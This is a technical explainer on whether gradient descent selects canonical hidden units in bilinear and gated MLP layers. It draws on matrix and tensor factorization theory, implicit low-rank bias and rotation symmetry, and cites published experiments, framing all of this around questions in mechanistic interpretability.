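# Does gradient descent select the hidden units of bilinear and gated layers?

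## What would it mean for training to choose a layer's hidden units?

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a block of a neural network that maps an input vector to a hidden vector, applies a nonlinear operation entry by entry, and maps the result to an output vector. Each entry of the hidden vector is a hidden unit, or neuron. Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, alternate MLPs with attention layers, and roughly two thirds of their parameters are in the MLPs.

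Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to explain a network's behaviour through its internal parts, and hidden units are the obvious candidates for those parts. However, many different settings of the weights compute the same function, and training ends at only one of them. If the function and the training procedure together allow only one set of hidden units, those units are a property of the learned solution. Otherwise, the units a researcher finds depend partly on the random initial weights.

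### Layers that multiply

Many current language models use a gated MLP, which computes two linear projections of its input and multiplies them. In the notation that Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) use in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, the layer is

y = P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)).

Here x is the input, W, V and P are weight matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and σ is an activation function, a fixed nonlinear function of one number that the layer applies to every entry of Vx. In the common variant, SwiGLU, σ(z) is z times the logistic sigmoid of z; DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 all use it. Leaving out σ gives the bilinear layer,

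y = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)),

in which multiplication is the only nonlinearity. (A constant 1 appended to x takes care of bias terms, so the formulas omit them.) The cost in performance seems small. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear layers reached the same loss as SwiGLU for the same training time, and a marginally worse loss for the same amount of data. An earlier comparison by Noam Shazeer had also found them competitive, though Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, cautioned that it covered only models of about 120 million parameters.

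Write w_h and v_h for row h of W and of V, and p_h for column h of P. These are the value vector, the gate vector and the output vector of hidden unit h. The unit computes the number (w_h·x)(v_h·x) and so contributes

p_h (w_h·x)(v_h·x)

to the output, which is the sum of these contributions over all h. Multiplying out the dot products gives entry i of the output as

y_i = Σ_jk T_ijk x_j x_k, with T_ijk = Σ_h P_ih W_hj V_hk.

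The three-way array T is called the layer tensor. It equals the sum of p_h ⊗ w_h ⊗ v_h over the hidden units, where p ⊗ w ⊗ v is the array with entries p_i w_j v_k. Sharkey argues for bilinear layers based on this formula, because it makes every output a sum of interactions between pairs of input features, which a researcher can examine pair by pair. In a standard MLP, the effect of one feature depends on all the others at once.

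An array of the form p ⊗ w ⊗ v is a rank-one tensor. A CP (canonical polyadic) factorization expresses a tensor as a sum of rank-one tensors, called components, and the tensor rank is the smallest number of components needed. The weights of a bilinear layer are therefore already a CP factorization of its layer tensor, with one component per hidden unit. The tensor rank can be no higher than the number of units, and it may well be lower. For instance, two units with the same w and v merge into one whose output vector is the sum of theirs. As Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, finding the rank of a tensor is NP-hard, so we should not expect a general method for finding the minimal number of units in a large trained layer.

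In a gated MLP, which includes the activation function σ, unit h contributes p_h (w_h·x) σ(v_h·x), and no fixed array T reproduces that for every x. So theorems about tensor factorization, which apply exactly to bilinear layers, are at best a guide for gated MLPs.

### When are two sets of units the same?

Four changes do not count as changing the units, because they leave each unit's contribution to the output the same: reordering the units, scaling one of a unit's three vectors up and another down by the same factor, flipping the signs of two of the three, and swapping w_h with v_h. Hidden units are canonical if they are uniquely determined apart from these changes.

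Fewer of these changes preserve the function of a gated MLP. SwiGLU treats the two projections differently, so swapping them alters the function, as does reversing the signs of the gate vector and one of the other two vectors. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool for studying individual gated units in language models. It distinguishes four cases by the signs of a unit's two projections, because the unit can behave quite differently in each. In a bilinear layer, two negative projections give the same product as two positive ones of equal size.

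None of this is enough to make the units of a bilinear layer canonical. Take two inputs, one output, and the function

x1² − x2² = (x1 + x2)(x1 − x2).

The left side is a layer with two hidden units. Each squares one input (w = v), and their output weights are 1 and −1. The right side is a layer with one hidden unit, whose value vector is (1, 1) and gate vector is (1, −1), so it multiplies the sum of the inputs by their difference. No reordering, rescaling, sign change or exchange turns the two squaring units into this one, but the two layers give the same output for every input.

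With a single output, the layer tensor is a matrix. The two squared units give the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), which has rank two. The product unit gives the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), which has rank one. Both matrices produce the same output because their diagonals match and their off-diagonal entries sum to zero. Only that sum matters off the diagonal, since x1x2 and x2x1 are equal. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their layer tensors agree after each is averaged with a copy of itself that has the two input indices swapped.

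Insisting on two squared units would not settle the matter either. The expression

(5/4 x1 + 3/4 x2)² − (3/4 x1 + 5/4 x2)²

also equals x1² − x2², and any a and b with a² − b² = 1 can replace 5/4 and 3/4. That is a continuous family of pairs, all with the same function.

### How training could break the tie

Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss, the measure of error on the training data. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow a smooth path. Weight settings that compute the same function have the same loss, so which of them training reaches depends on the starting weights and how training changes them. Implicit bias is a training procedure's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, when no penalty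 term in the loss favors them.

Such a preference could determine the units when the function alone does not. Suppose, for illustration, that a procedure favoured weights with a small sum of squares. The units x1² and −x2² have a combined sum of squares of 6, since each has three vectors of length 1. The product unit, rescaled so that its three vectors are equally long, has a sum of about 4.8, and the pair with coefficients 5/4 and 3/4, rescaled in the same way, has a sum of about 9.9. The procedure would favour the product unit over both pairs, although all three compute the same function and no amount of data could distinguish them.

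Gradient descent need not have that preference. Theoretical work has shown that when gradient descent starts near zero on tensor factorizations, it tends to use few components. This tendency may or may not extend to a preference for particular components, which are what matter to someone who wants to study hidden units.

### What depends on it for interpretability

The usual vocabulary comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A privileged basis is a set of coordinate directions that the architecture makes special. Word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent its vocabulary, have no privileged basis, because applying any invertible matrix to them and its inverse to the weights that follow changes the coordinates but leaves the model otherwise identical. An activation function that acts on each entry separately prevents such arbitrary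 changes of coordinates. According to Elhage and colleagues, asking whether a neuron is interpretable makes sense only in a privileged basis, and even there the features that a network represents need not line up with its neurons.

In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) write that the neurons of ordinary MLPs "act as a privileged basis". They consider this a drawback because it stops researchers from switching to whatever basis makes the computation clearest, and they favor bilinear layers because those allow the switch. Their method picks an output direction u and collects the layer's effect on it into one symmetric matrix. With that matrix's eigenvectors e_i and eigenvalues λ_i, the output along u becomes a sum of squares, Σ_i λ_i (e_i·x)². Applied to x1² − x2², the method returns the units x1² and −x2² whether the trained layer contained those two units or the single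 product (x1 + x2)(x1 − x2). Sharkey had similarly called any choice of feature directions for the linear maps inside a bilinear layer "somewhat arbitrary", and proposed singular vectors or statistically independent directions as candidates.

Strictly, the multiplication in a bilinear layer also acts entry by entry. Rotating the hidden vector turns each coordinate into a weighted sum of many products, which a single hidden unit cannot in general compute, so the hidden coordinates pass the architectural test. But the test is too weak to identify a unique set of units, since both layers for x1² − x2² pass it with different units. If the units were canonical, the hidden coordinates would be a privileged basis in a stronger sense, because the architecture, the function and the training procedure would all single them out. Studying them one by one would then be justified. Otherwise, they are one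 description among many, and a researcher who prefers eigenvectors loses only a record of how this particular layer happened to store its function.

Current tools reflect both attitudes. GLUScope is for examining individual units, whereas Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues want a measure of network similarity that gives the same score whether one neuron carries out a computation or many share it.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) argue that if coordinates are arbitrary, reading information off single neurons recovers nothing that a random direction would not, while methods that ignore the choice of coordinates miss real structure if those coordinates are privileged. They measured 12 language models and found that the models' own axes matched those of other models better than randomly rotated axes did, but much worse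 than the best rotation could. They tested the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer of a transformer adds its output, and did not test MLP units. They also treat "canonical" as a matter of degree, whereas in the sense defined above, units are either fixed or not.

The axes of the residual stream have a special status in trained transformers, although nothing in the architecture singles them out. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, an optimizer that normalizes its updates separately for each dimension. If that is right, training can favor particular coordinates even when the function doesn't determine them. Canonical units in a bilinear layer might require this kind of effect.

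### Three claims that need separate evidence

Saying that training chooses a layer's hidden units conflates three claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

One possibility is that training finds a low-rank function, which a few components can express even though the layer has room for many. Small image classifiers show signs of this. On handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues kept only ten eigenvectors per digit from a model of dimension 300 and lost less than one percent in accuracy. But the eigenvectors depend only on the function, so the result would be the same for every set of hidden units that computes it.

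Another claim is that the function and training together determine the hidden units. This might be true because the function has only one minimal set of units, as is the case for some tensors, or because it has several and the implicit bias of training reliably leads to the same one. Low rank alone does not guarantee a single set. The rank of x1² − x2² could hardly be lower, but its units are still undetermined unless something besides the function selects them.

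The remaining claim is that two networks trained from different random seeds end up with matching units. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tested this in ordinary deep networks by pairing neurons one to one between networks. Units can fail to match even where function and training fix them, because two runs may learn somewhat different functions. They can also match for reasons that have little to do with the function. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, gave two image networks identical frozen early layers and trained the rest separately. Freezing just two blocks made the neurons in the later layers correlate significantly better between the networks.

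Their other experiments show that a network can have a privileged basis that other networks don't share. They rotated a layer of a trained image classifier at random, froze it, and retrained the layers after it on the same data. The later layers could not undo the rotation, and when they repeated this layer by layer through the network, accuracy fell about as far as if the frozen layers had never learned anything. So the directions of individual neurons mattered to each network, but networks trained from different random starts did not converge on the same neurons, even when they were very wide.

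Bilinear autoencoders, which are closer to bilinear layers, provide similar evidence. They re-express a network's internal activations through latents that are each a product of two projections, much like a bilinear layer's hidden units. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that the input subspace these autoencoders recover is stable, but the individual components are not.

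## Why does a low-rank bias in matrix factorization leave the hidden units undetermined?

Taking the gate projection out of a bilinear layer leaves a two-layer linear network, y = P(Wx). Hidden unit h now has only two vectors, p_h and w_h, and contributes p_h (w_h·x) to the output. The network as a whole multiplies its input by the product matrix

M = PW = Σ_h p_h ⊗ w_h,

the two-vector counterpart of the layer tensor. Training such a network amounts to factorizing a matrix, and the rank of M is the smallest number of hidden units that could compute the same function. Much of the theory of low-rank bias began with this case. It also shows how training can strongly favor low rank and still have no preference at all among sets of hidden units.

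### From small norms to low rank

A common test is matrix completion. The training data are some entries of an unknown low-rank matrix, and the network has to fill in the rest. With enough hidden units, PW can be any matrix, so infinitely many solutions fit the data, and most of them have the wrong values for the missing entries. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues found in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) that gradient descent started near zero often recovers the right values anyway. In one simulation, it recovered a symmetric 50×50 matrix of rank two from 300 random measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries, although a symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries.

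Gunasekar and colleagues based their explanation on singular values. Every matrix is a sum Σ_r σ_r a_r ⊗ b_r, where the a_r are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, as are the b_r, and the singular values σ_r are positive. The number of terms is the rank, and the sum of the σ_r is the nuclear norm. They conjectured that with small enough steps and starting weights, gradient descent reaches the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this only for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that their product is the same in any order.

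Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, had doubts. On 100×100 matrices of rank five and ten, gradient descent agreed with the minimum-nuclear-norm solution when the data included many entries. With few entries the two came apart, and gradient descent accepted a higher nuclear norm in return for a lower effective rank, a continuous version of rank. They also derived how each singular value of M moves under gradient flow. For two layers the law is

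dσ_r/dt = 2 σ_r g_r,

where g_r is the rate at which the loss falls as σ_r increases. Each singular value thus grows in proportion to its own size, which gives a head start a lasting effect. Take their solution for a network trained on a single measurement, and suppose that two singular values both start at one millionth but the second has half the pull g_r of the first. When the first reaches 1, the second is still at one thousandth. If gradient descent acted on M directly, without the factorization, the second would be at about one half. (A similar law holds for the components of a tensor.)

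Two papers from 2020 showed that gradient descent on a matrix factorization does not always find the solution of smallest nuclear norm. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a 4×4 completion problem in which the solution of smallest nuclear norm has rank two and norm 400. Gradient flow from an infinitesimal initialization instead goes to a rank-one solution with nuclear norm 20,002.

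*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) uses one counterexample to rule out every norm as an explanation for implicit regularization. The task is to complete a 2×2 matrix with 1 in both off-diagonal positions, 0 at the lower right and an unknown x at the upper left. Every exact solution has determinant −1 and therefore rank two. At x = 0 both singular values equal 1. As x grows, one goes to infinity and the other to zero, so the matrix gets closer to rank one. Minimizing any norm would keep x bounded, whereas minimizing the distance to rank one would send it to infinity.

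Under the growth law, a singular value changes in proportion to its own size, so it cannot reach zero in finite time and the determinant of M keeps its initial sign. With the usual random starting weights, that sign is positive half the time. A positive determinant means that x times the lower-right entry exceeds the product of the off-diagonal entries. As the network fits the data, that product approaches 1 and the lower-right entry approaches 0, so x must grow without limit. Every norm then goes to infinity while the distance to the nearest rank-one matrix goes to zero.

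This argument assumes that the loss goes to zero. Razin and Cohen proved this for two layers started at a multiple of the identity and observed it in experiments for other cases. The divergence also depends on the entry being exactly 0, since a small nonzero entry gives a finite, though possibly very large, x. Razin and Cohen proposed thinking of the bias as minimizing rank, and in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024), Razin extends that view to networks equivalent to tensor factorizations.

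### Does low rank come from gradient descent?

The low-rank bias might come from the parameterization instead of from gradient descent. Perhaps most weight settings that fit the data have a nearly low-rank product, in which case almost any fitting method would find one. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, examined this by comparing gradient descent with Guess & Check, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random until a draw fits the training data.

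Width and depth have opposite effects on how well Guess & Check generalizes. As the network gets wider, its solutions become no better on unseen measurements than a single random draw that ignores the data. The theorem covers linear networks and some nonlinear ones, and for Gaussian weights the advantage over a random draw shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. This happens because the entries of the product matrix in a very wide network with random weights behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so fitting some combinations of them gives no information about the rest. However, in experiments on 5×5 targets of rank one, with 15 measurements and eight trials per setting, two-layer linear networks trained by gradient descent generalized well at every width tested.

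Depth helps Guess & Check because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one before any data is used. For linear networks and a rank-one target, Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability of a bad solution falls in inverse proportion to depth. Their theorem on width holds for a fixed threshold on the training loss, and leaves open whether Guess & Check would do better with a stricter one. Still, an MLP layer is wide and has few weight matrices in sequence, so the result on width is the closer analogue, and in that setting the low rank seems to depend on gradient descent.

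### One direction at a time

The growth law also implies an order of learning. Li and colleagues work through the case where the training data include every entry of a symmetric target with positive eigenvalues μ_i, and M starts at α times the identity for some small α. Each singular value then follows

σ_i(t) = α μ_i / (α + (μ_i − α) e^(−2 μ_i t)),

which stays near zero until about t = log(1/α) / (2μ_i) and then rises quickly to μ_i. With α equal to one millionth and eigenvalues 2 and 1, the rises come at about t = 3.5 and t = 6.9. Between those times M is almost exactly the best rank-one approximation of the target.

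When only some of the target matrix's entries are observed, they argue that gradient flow from infinitesimally small starting weights follows an algorithm they call Greedy Low-Rank Learning. It first finds the best rank-one solution it can reach. If that does not minimize the loss, it adds a tiny new term in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, retrains all the terms together at rank two, and so on. The proof for the later stages needs technical assumptions, including that each stage has a single best direction. In simulations with 30 percent of the entries of a 20×20, rank-three target, gradient descent followed the algorithm's path more closely when the starting weights were smaller.

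Both examples leave open how M reaches the right directions from a random start. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, solve this for gradient flow when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The target is then a matrix C that describes how outputs vary with inputs. P starts at zero, and W starts with random perpendicular rows whose squared length is proportional to a small number ρ.

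Training has two phases. In the first, whose length does not depend on ρ, the singular directions of M turn toward those of C, while the singular values of M remain of order ρ and the loss stays at its initial value. The squared error in the span of the top k directions shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(σ_k − σ_{k+1})t), where σ_k is now the k-th singular value of C, so alignment is fast when the gap between neighbouring singular values is large. The second phase is longer by a factor of log(1/ρ). By time s·log(1/ρ), a network with enough hidden units has learned the singular values of C above 1/(2s) and almost nothing of the rest, which matches the timing in the formula above. In a small network, the loss falls in steps, one for each singular value. In the limit of a very large network with many directions to learn, the steps merge into a smooth decline.

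These directions belong to M, which is a sum over all the hidden units, so they need not correspond to individual hidden units switching on one after another.

### Rotating the hidden units

Let Q be any rotation or reflection of the hidden coordinates. Replacing W by QW and P by PQᵀ makes each new hidden unit a mixture of the old ones. The product is unchanged because PQᵀQW = PW, and the total squared weight is unchanged because Q preserves lengths. The loss and any penalty on the total squared weight are therefore the same for both sets of units.

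Gradient flow cannot either. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to M. The weights move according to

dP/dt = −G Wᵀ and dW/dt = −Pᵀ G.

Multiplying the first equation by Qᵀ on the right and the second by Q on the left gives the same two equations for PQᵀ and QW. So if one network starts with another's weights rotated by Q, its weights stay rotated by Q throughout training, and the two networks always compute the same function. By the same calculation, this also holds for gradient descent with finite steps. Gunasekar and colleagues had made a related observation about symmetric factorizations, where the product's motion depends only on the product itself, not on how the weights factorize it.

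If the starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and equal variance, their probability density depends only on the sum of their squares, so a start and its rotated copy are equally likely. Training preserves the rotation, so every rotated version of a trained network's hidden units is as probable as the version the run produced. The same is true of Guess & Check with Gaussian draws. Drawing the starting weights uniformly from an interval would make some rotations more likely than others, but that preference would come from how the weights were drawn, not from the data.

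Training removes some freedom. As with word embeddings, the function alone would allow any invertible matrix in place of Q, even one that stretches and skews the units. However, gradient flow conserves the matrix WWᵀ − PᵀP, which Martin and colleagues call the imbalance, so it stays near zero if the weights start near zero. When the imbalance is exactly zero, every unit is balanced, with |p_h| = |w_h|. M then determines both PPᵀ and WᵀW, so two balanced sets of weights with the same M can differ only by a rotation. The implicit bias thus narrows the possible changes of the hidden coordinates from all invertible ones to rotations, but it doesn't favor any particular rotation.

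The smallest example is a network with two hidden units that has learned the 2×2 identity matrix. In one balanced solution, the first unit has p = w = (1, 0) and the second has p = w = (0, 1), so each unit copies one input to one output. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives units with p = w = (1, 1)/√2 and p = w = (−1, 1)/√2. Their contributions are the matrices with rows (½, ½), (½, ½) and rows (½, −½), (−½, ½), which also add up to the identity. Both solutions have a total squared weight of 4. In the first, a researcher would find one unit for each input, and in the second, a unit for the sum of the inputs and a unit for their difference. With Gaussian starts near zero, all rotation angles are equally likely, so the units would come within 5 degrees of the axes in only about one run in nine.

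The hidden units need not lie along the target's singular directions, even when those directions are unique up to sign and training finds them. The directions are arbitrary for the identity, whose singular values are equal, but unique up to sign for a target with distinct singular values. For example, suppose the target has 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and training starts from the 45-degree pair scaled down to a thousandth of its length. M then starts at one millionth of the identity, as in the example with eigenvalues 2 and 1. After the first rise, at t = 3.5, the units have p = w = (1, 0) and p = w = (−1, 0), so both contribute to the first direction. After the second rise, they have p = w = (1, 0.71) and p = w = (−1, 0.71). The product is now the target, whose singular directions are the two axes, but neither unit lies along an axis. The total squared weight is 6, the same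 as it would be if each unit lay along its own axis.

A low-rank M can also have many active hidden units. In a network with 100 hidden units that has learned a rank-two matrix, a random rotation will typically spread the two directions over all 100. Training determines two subspaces, one spanned by the input directions b_r and the other by the output directions a_r. In a balanced solution, every w_h lies in the first subspace and every p_h in the second, but their positions within those subspaces depend on the random initialization.

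Anything that selects particular units has to break the rotation symmetry. The optimizer might do this, and Adam lacks the symmetry because it scales each parameter's update separately. The gate might also break it. If each of the two axis-aligned units has a gate vector equal to its value vector, the layer's two outputs are x1² and x2². Rotating all three vectors of each unit by 45 degrees, as before, changes the first output to √2 x1x2, so the rotation no longer preserves the layer's function.

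## Why does gradient descent on a tensor factorization use few components?

Adding the gate vector back turns the product matrix M into the layer tensor T. This removes the rotation symmetry that left the hidden units of a linear network undetermined, and it changes how fast the units grow. Razin, Maman and Cohen (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in Tensor Factorization*, derived a growth law for tensors of any order N, where the order is the number of indices (two for a matrix, three for a layer tensor). The law applies to single components, so in a bilinear layer it describes individual hidden units. The useful law for matrices described singular values, which belong to the sum over all hidden units.

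### A unit's three vectors grow together

Razin and colleagues study tensor completion, in which the training data are some entries of an unknown tensor. Their results on growth also hold for any smooth loss that depends on the weights only through the tensor, including the loss of a bilinear layer. Each training example specifies values for the sums Σ_jk T_ijk x_j x_k, so training the layer means finding a tensor from weighted sums of its entries.

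Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to T, and leave out the index h. Under gradient flow, the vectors of one hidden unit move according to

dp_i/dt = −Σ_jk G_ijk w_j v_k,

dw_j/dt = −Σ_ik G_ijk p_i v_k,

dv_k/dt = −Σ_ij G_ijk p_i w_j.

Multiplying the first equation by p_i and summing over i gives p·dp/dt = −Σ_ijk G_ijk p_i w_j v_k. Doing the same with the other two equations gives the same sum for w·dw/dt and v·dv/dt. Since p·dp/dt is half the rate of change of |p|², the squared lengths |p|², |w|² and |v|² all change at the same rate, so their differences stay constant throughout training.

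A unit that starts near zero therefore becomes nearly balanced if it grows. Suppose each of its vectors has ten entries, drawn with a standard deviation of 0.01. The squared lengths then start at around 0.001 and typically differ by about 0.0006, a large relative difference. If the unit grows until its squared lengths are close to 1, they still differ by about 0.0006, which is negligible at that size.

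The same calculation works for a bilinear layer inside a deeper network, because G is then the gradient at the current values of the other weights. The result is weaker than the conserved imbalance of a linear network, which also links the vectors of different units. In a bilinear layer, only the differences within each unit stay constant in general. Balance therefore determines how a unit's size is split among its three vectors, and this split doesn't affect whether units are canonical.

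### The growth law

The component norm c = |p||w||v| measures how large a contribution the unit makes to the tensor. From the equations above,

dc/dt = γ (|w|²|v|² + |p|²|v|² + |p|²|w|²), with γ = −Σ_ijk G_ijk p̂_i ŵ_j v̂_k,

where the hats mark vectors rescaled to length 1. The number γ measures the fit between the component's direction and the negative gradient. It is the rate at which the loss would fall if the component grew without turning. For a bilinear layer with squared error (halved, by convention), γ is the average over the training data of

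(r·p̂)(ŵ·x)(v̂·x),

where r is the remaining error, the desired output minus the actual one. So a unit grows if its output correlates with the error that the whole layer still makes, and it shrinks if the correlation is negative.

In a balanced unit, each vector has length c^(1/3), and the bracket becomes 3c^(4/3). For a tensor of order N, the same steps give

dc/dt = N γ c^(2 − 2/N).

With N = 2 this is 2γc, the exponential growth familiar from matrices. With N = 3 the exponent is 4/3, so the relative growth rate, 3γc^(1/3), also rises as the unit grows. Razin and colleagues note that the law has the same form as the one Arora and colleagues found for singular values, with the order of the tensor in place of the number of layers. For units not exactly balanced, they prove upper and lower bounds on dc/dt that approach the law once the squared lengths are large compared with the differences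 between them.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two units in a layer tensor start with component norms of one millionth and half a millionth, and γ stays at 1 for both. When N = 3, the law implies that c^(−1/3), which is one divided by the length of the unit's vectors, falls by 1 per unit of time. For the first unit, it falls from 100 to 1 by t = 99, when the component norm is also 1. For the second, it falls from about 126 to about 27 in the same time, so the norm is only about 0.00005. The ratio of the norms has grown from 2 to about 20,000. For matrices, both norms would have grown by the same factor, e^(2t), and their ratio would still be 2.

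The table gives this example and some variations on it, all with γ = 1.

| Order of the tensor | Norm of the larger unit at the start | Norm of the smaller unit at the start | Norm of the smaller unit when the larger reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000001 | 50% of the larger | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 50% of the larger | 0.00005 |
| 4 | 0.000001 | 50% of the larger | 0.000006 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 99% of the larger | 0.42 |
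| 3 | 0.000000001 | 99% of the larger | 0.012 |

The last two rows show why theorists care about starting close to zero. When one unit is only one percent ahead, both units become large if they start at one millionth. If they start a thousand times smaller, the same lead produces a ratio of more than eighty to one. In a matrix factorization with equal γ, the size of the start would not affect the ratio.

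In real training γ does not stay constant, and its decline is what keeps the number of large units down. Once a unit is large, it fits some part of the target, and the remaining error in that direction goes to about zero. Units that pointed in roughly the same direction lose their pull while they are still tiny. If there is error left elsewhere, it takes a long time for another unit to grow large enough to fit it, and then that unit also grows quickly. When no error is left, all the other units remain near zero. (Like the singular values of a matrix factorization, they never reach it exactly.)

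Gradient descent on a tensor factorization leaves most hidden units contributing almost nothing to the output. This is a stronger bias than a preference for low-rank functions, since a linear network can spread a low-rank function over all its hidden units.

Which units grow depends on their direction as well as their size. With constant γ and N = 3, a unit whose vectors start at length ℓ takes about 1/(γℓ) to become large, so a unit with half the length of another but more than twice its γ becomes large first. Units also turn as they grow. As long as every unit is small, G hardly changes, so this turning can only raise a balanced unit's γ.

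### A theorem about the first component

The growth law makes low rank plausible but does not prove it, because it does not describe how the γ of different units will develop. Razin and colleagues prove a stronger result under three assumptions.

They use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for errors above a threshold, and they set the threshold below the absolute value of every observed entry. All the errors are then in the linear part while T is near zero, so G is exactly constant during that stage. They also assume that every component is exactly balanced at the start, and that a leading component has positive γ and vectors longer than those of all the others by a certain factor. For a tensor of order three, this factor is |G|/γ, where |G| is the norm of the gradient at zero and γ belongs to the leading component. No component can have a γ above |G|, so none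 of the others can catch up even if it points in the best possible direction.

Suppose this start is multiplied by a factor α. For any chosen time span, distance and accuracy, if α is small enough, T leaves the neighbourhood of zero and then follows the path of a one-component factorization to within that accuracy. It does so until the time runs out or T reaches that distance from zero. When T leaves the neighbourhood, the leading component's norm no longer depends on α, while the other components' norms are still of order α^N. It follows that if all such one-component paths converge uniformly to the same tensor, the full factorization also converges to it, however many components it has.

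The theorem covers only the first component that training learns. If the target has rank five, training at first follows a rank-one path and then has to leave it, and the theorem does not describe what happens after that. Its conditions are also demanding. The sufficient value of α shrinks exponentially with the time span and with the square of the distance. For the leading component, the γ of a random direction in a 10×10×10 tensor is typically around one thirtieth of |G|, so a component in such a direction would have to start with vectors some thirty times longer than any others, which practically never happens with Gaussian starting weights. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, low rank may well emerge without it, though the evidence then has to come from experiments or other theorems.

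### Five components out of a thousand

In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues built a 10×10×10×10 tensor from five random components, scaled it to norm 1, and used 2,000 of its 10,000 entries as training data. The factorization had 1,000 components, enough to express any tensor of that size, and 40,000 weights. They trained it by gradient descent on the squared error, starting from random weights with a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.01 or 0.005.

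With a small enough start, exactly five components moved substantially away from zero, one after another, and the result reconstructed the whole target accurately. Each one stayed near zero for a while and then rose quickly, as the growth law predicts. The effect was stronger for smaller starts, but going below 0.005 made no noticeable difference. (That there were five does not yet mean that they were the same five from which the target was built.)

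A similar experiment used a tensor of the same order as a layer tensor. The target was a 10×10×10 tensor of rank three, with 300 observed entries and 100 available components. The components again emerged one by one, and the solution had low rank. The same pattern appeared with the Huber loss, and also when the data were 2,000 random weighted sums of the entries. Such sums are closer to what a bilinear layer gets from its training examples.

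When Razin and colleagues trained on fewer observed entries, the solutions had a lower rank than the target. This fits the idea that training finds a low-rank tensor that agrees with the data, whether or not the true tensor has such a low rank. The number of large units can therefore depend on the amount of data.

### Deeper factorizations, and a less tidy picture

*Implicit Regularization with Polynomial Growth in Deep Tensor Factorization* (Hariz, Kadri and colleagues, 2022) replaces each vector in a component with a product of k square matrices and a vector. The squared norms of the matrices and vectors still change at equal rates. Under exact balance, the growth rate of a component's norm, computed from its vectors without the matrices, has exponent 2 − 2/N + k. For order three, adding one matrix per vector raises the exponent from 4/3 to 7/3, which further increases the advantage of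 components that start larger.

They ran more than 1,500 trainings on a 10×10×10×10 target of rank five with 20 percent of the entries observed, varying the depth k from 0 to 5 and the size and seed of the starting weights. They counted the components whose final norm was above 1. At larger depths, the count was consistently near five. At depth zero, the ordinary factorization that Razin and colleagues studied, the count depended heavily on the starting weights and was mostly high.

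The high-rank outcome that Hariz and colleagues report is a caveat to the thousand-component experiment. They illustrate it with starting vectors at standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.005, the two smaller scales that Razin and colleagues used, so the size of the start does not explain the discrepancy by itself. The size of the target or the choice of step sizes might explain it; Razin and colleagues scaled their target to norm 1 and adapted the step size during training. Some of Hariz and colleagues' depth-zero runs found low-rank solutions, and many of their high-rank solutions also fitted the observed entries. It seems safest to say that an ordinary factorization can use few components, but whether it does is sensitive to the details of training.

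A stronger bias was not always better. With 85 percent of the entries missing, the best run at depth zero had 14 large components and a validation loss of about 0.00003. The best run at depth five had three large components, fewer than the target's five, and a validation loss of about 0.8.

Hariz and colleagues found that training did not reach a low-rank solution if the initialization was too large, and took a prohibitive number of steps if it was too small. The growth law explains why a small initialization is slow. For an order-three tensor, the waiting time is proportional to 1/ℓ, so an initialization ten times smaller takes ten times as long, whereas for a matrix the time grows only with the logarithm of 1/ℓ.

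The first problem has several forms. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) describes how learning in large CP factorizations depends on the width, the size of the target and the variance of the starting weights. If the starting weights are large, the target is negligible next to the random tensor they produce, and the factorization spends most of its training shrinking that tensor towards zero. Another possible regime is "lazy" training, in which the network behaves as if it were linear in its weights and learns no new features. The competition between units described above occurs in neither regime. The boundaries between regimes shift with the number of hidden units and the dimension of the data, so whether a given standard deviation of the starting weights is small or large depends on both.

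### Do real data have low tensor rank?

A bias towards few components helps a network generalize only if a few components can fit the data. Razin and colleagues tested this on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes in the same format). They converted each image to 784 binary pixels and treated a function of such an image as a tensor of order 784, with one entry for every possible image. For each of the ten classes, they fitted a tensor of rank between 1 and 15 to give 1 for images in the class and 0 for others.

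The control experiments replaced the images with random noise or shuffled the labels. A rank-one tensor has roughly 784 · 2 = 1,568 free parameters, too few to memorize the 60,000 training images. It still fit the original data accurately, and the fit carried over to test images. With noise images or shuffled labels, the rank-one error was close to the variance of the labels, which is the error from always predicting the average.

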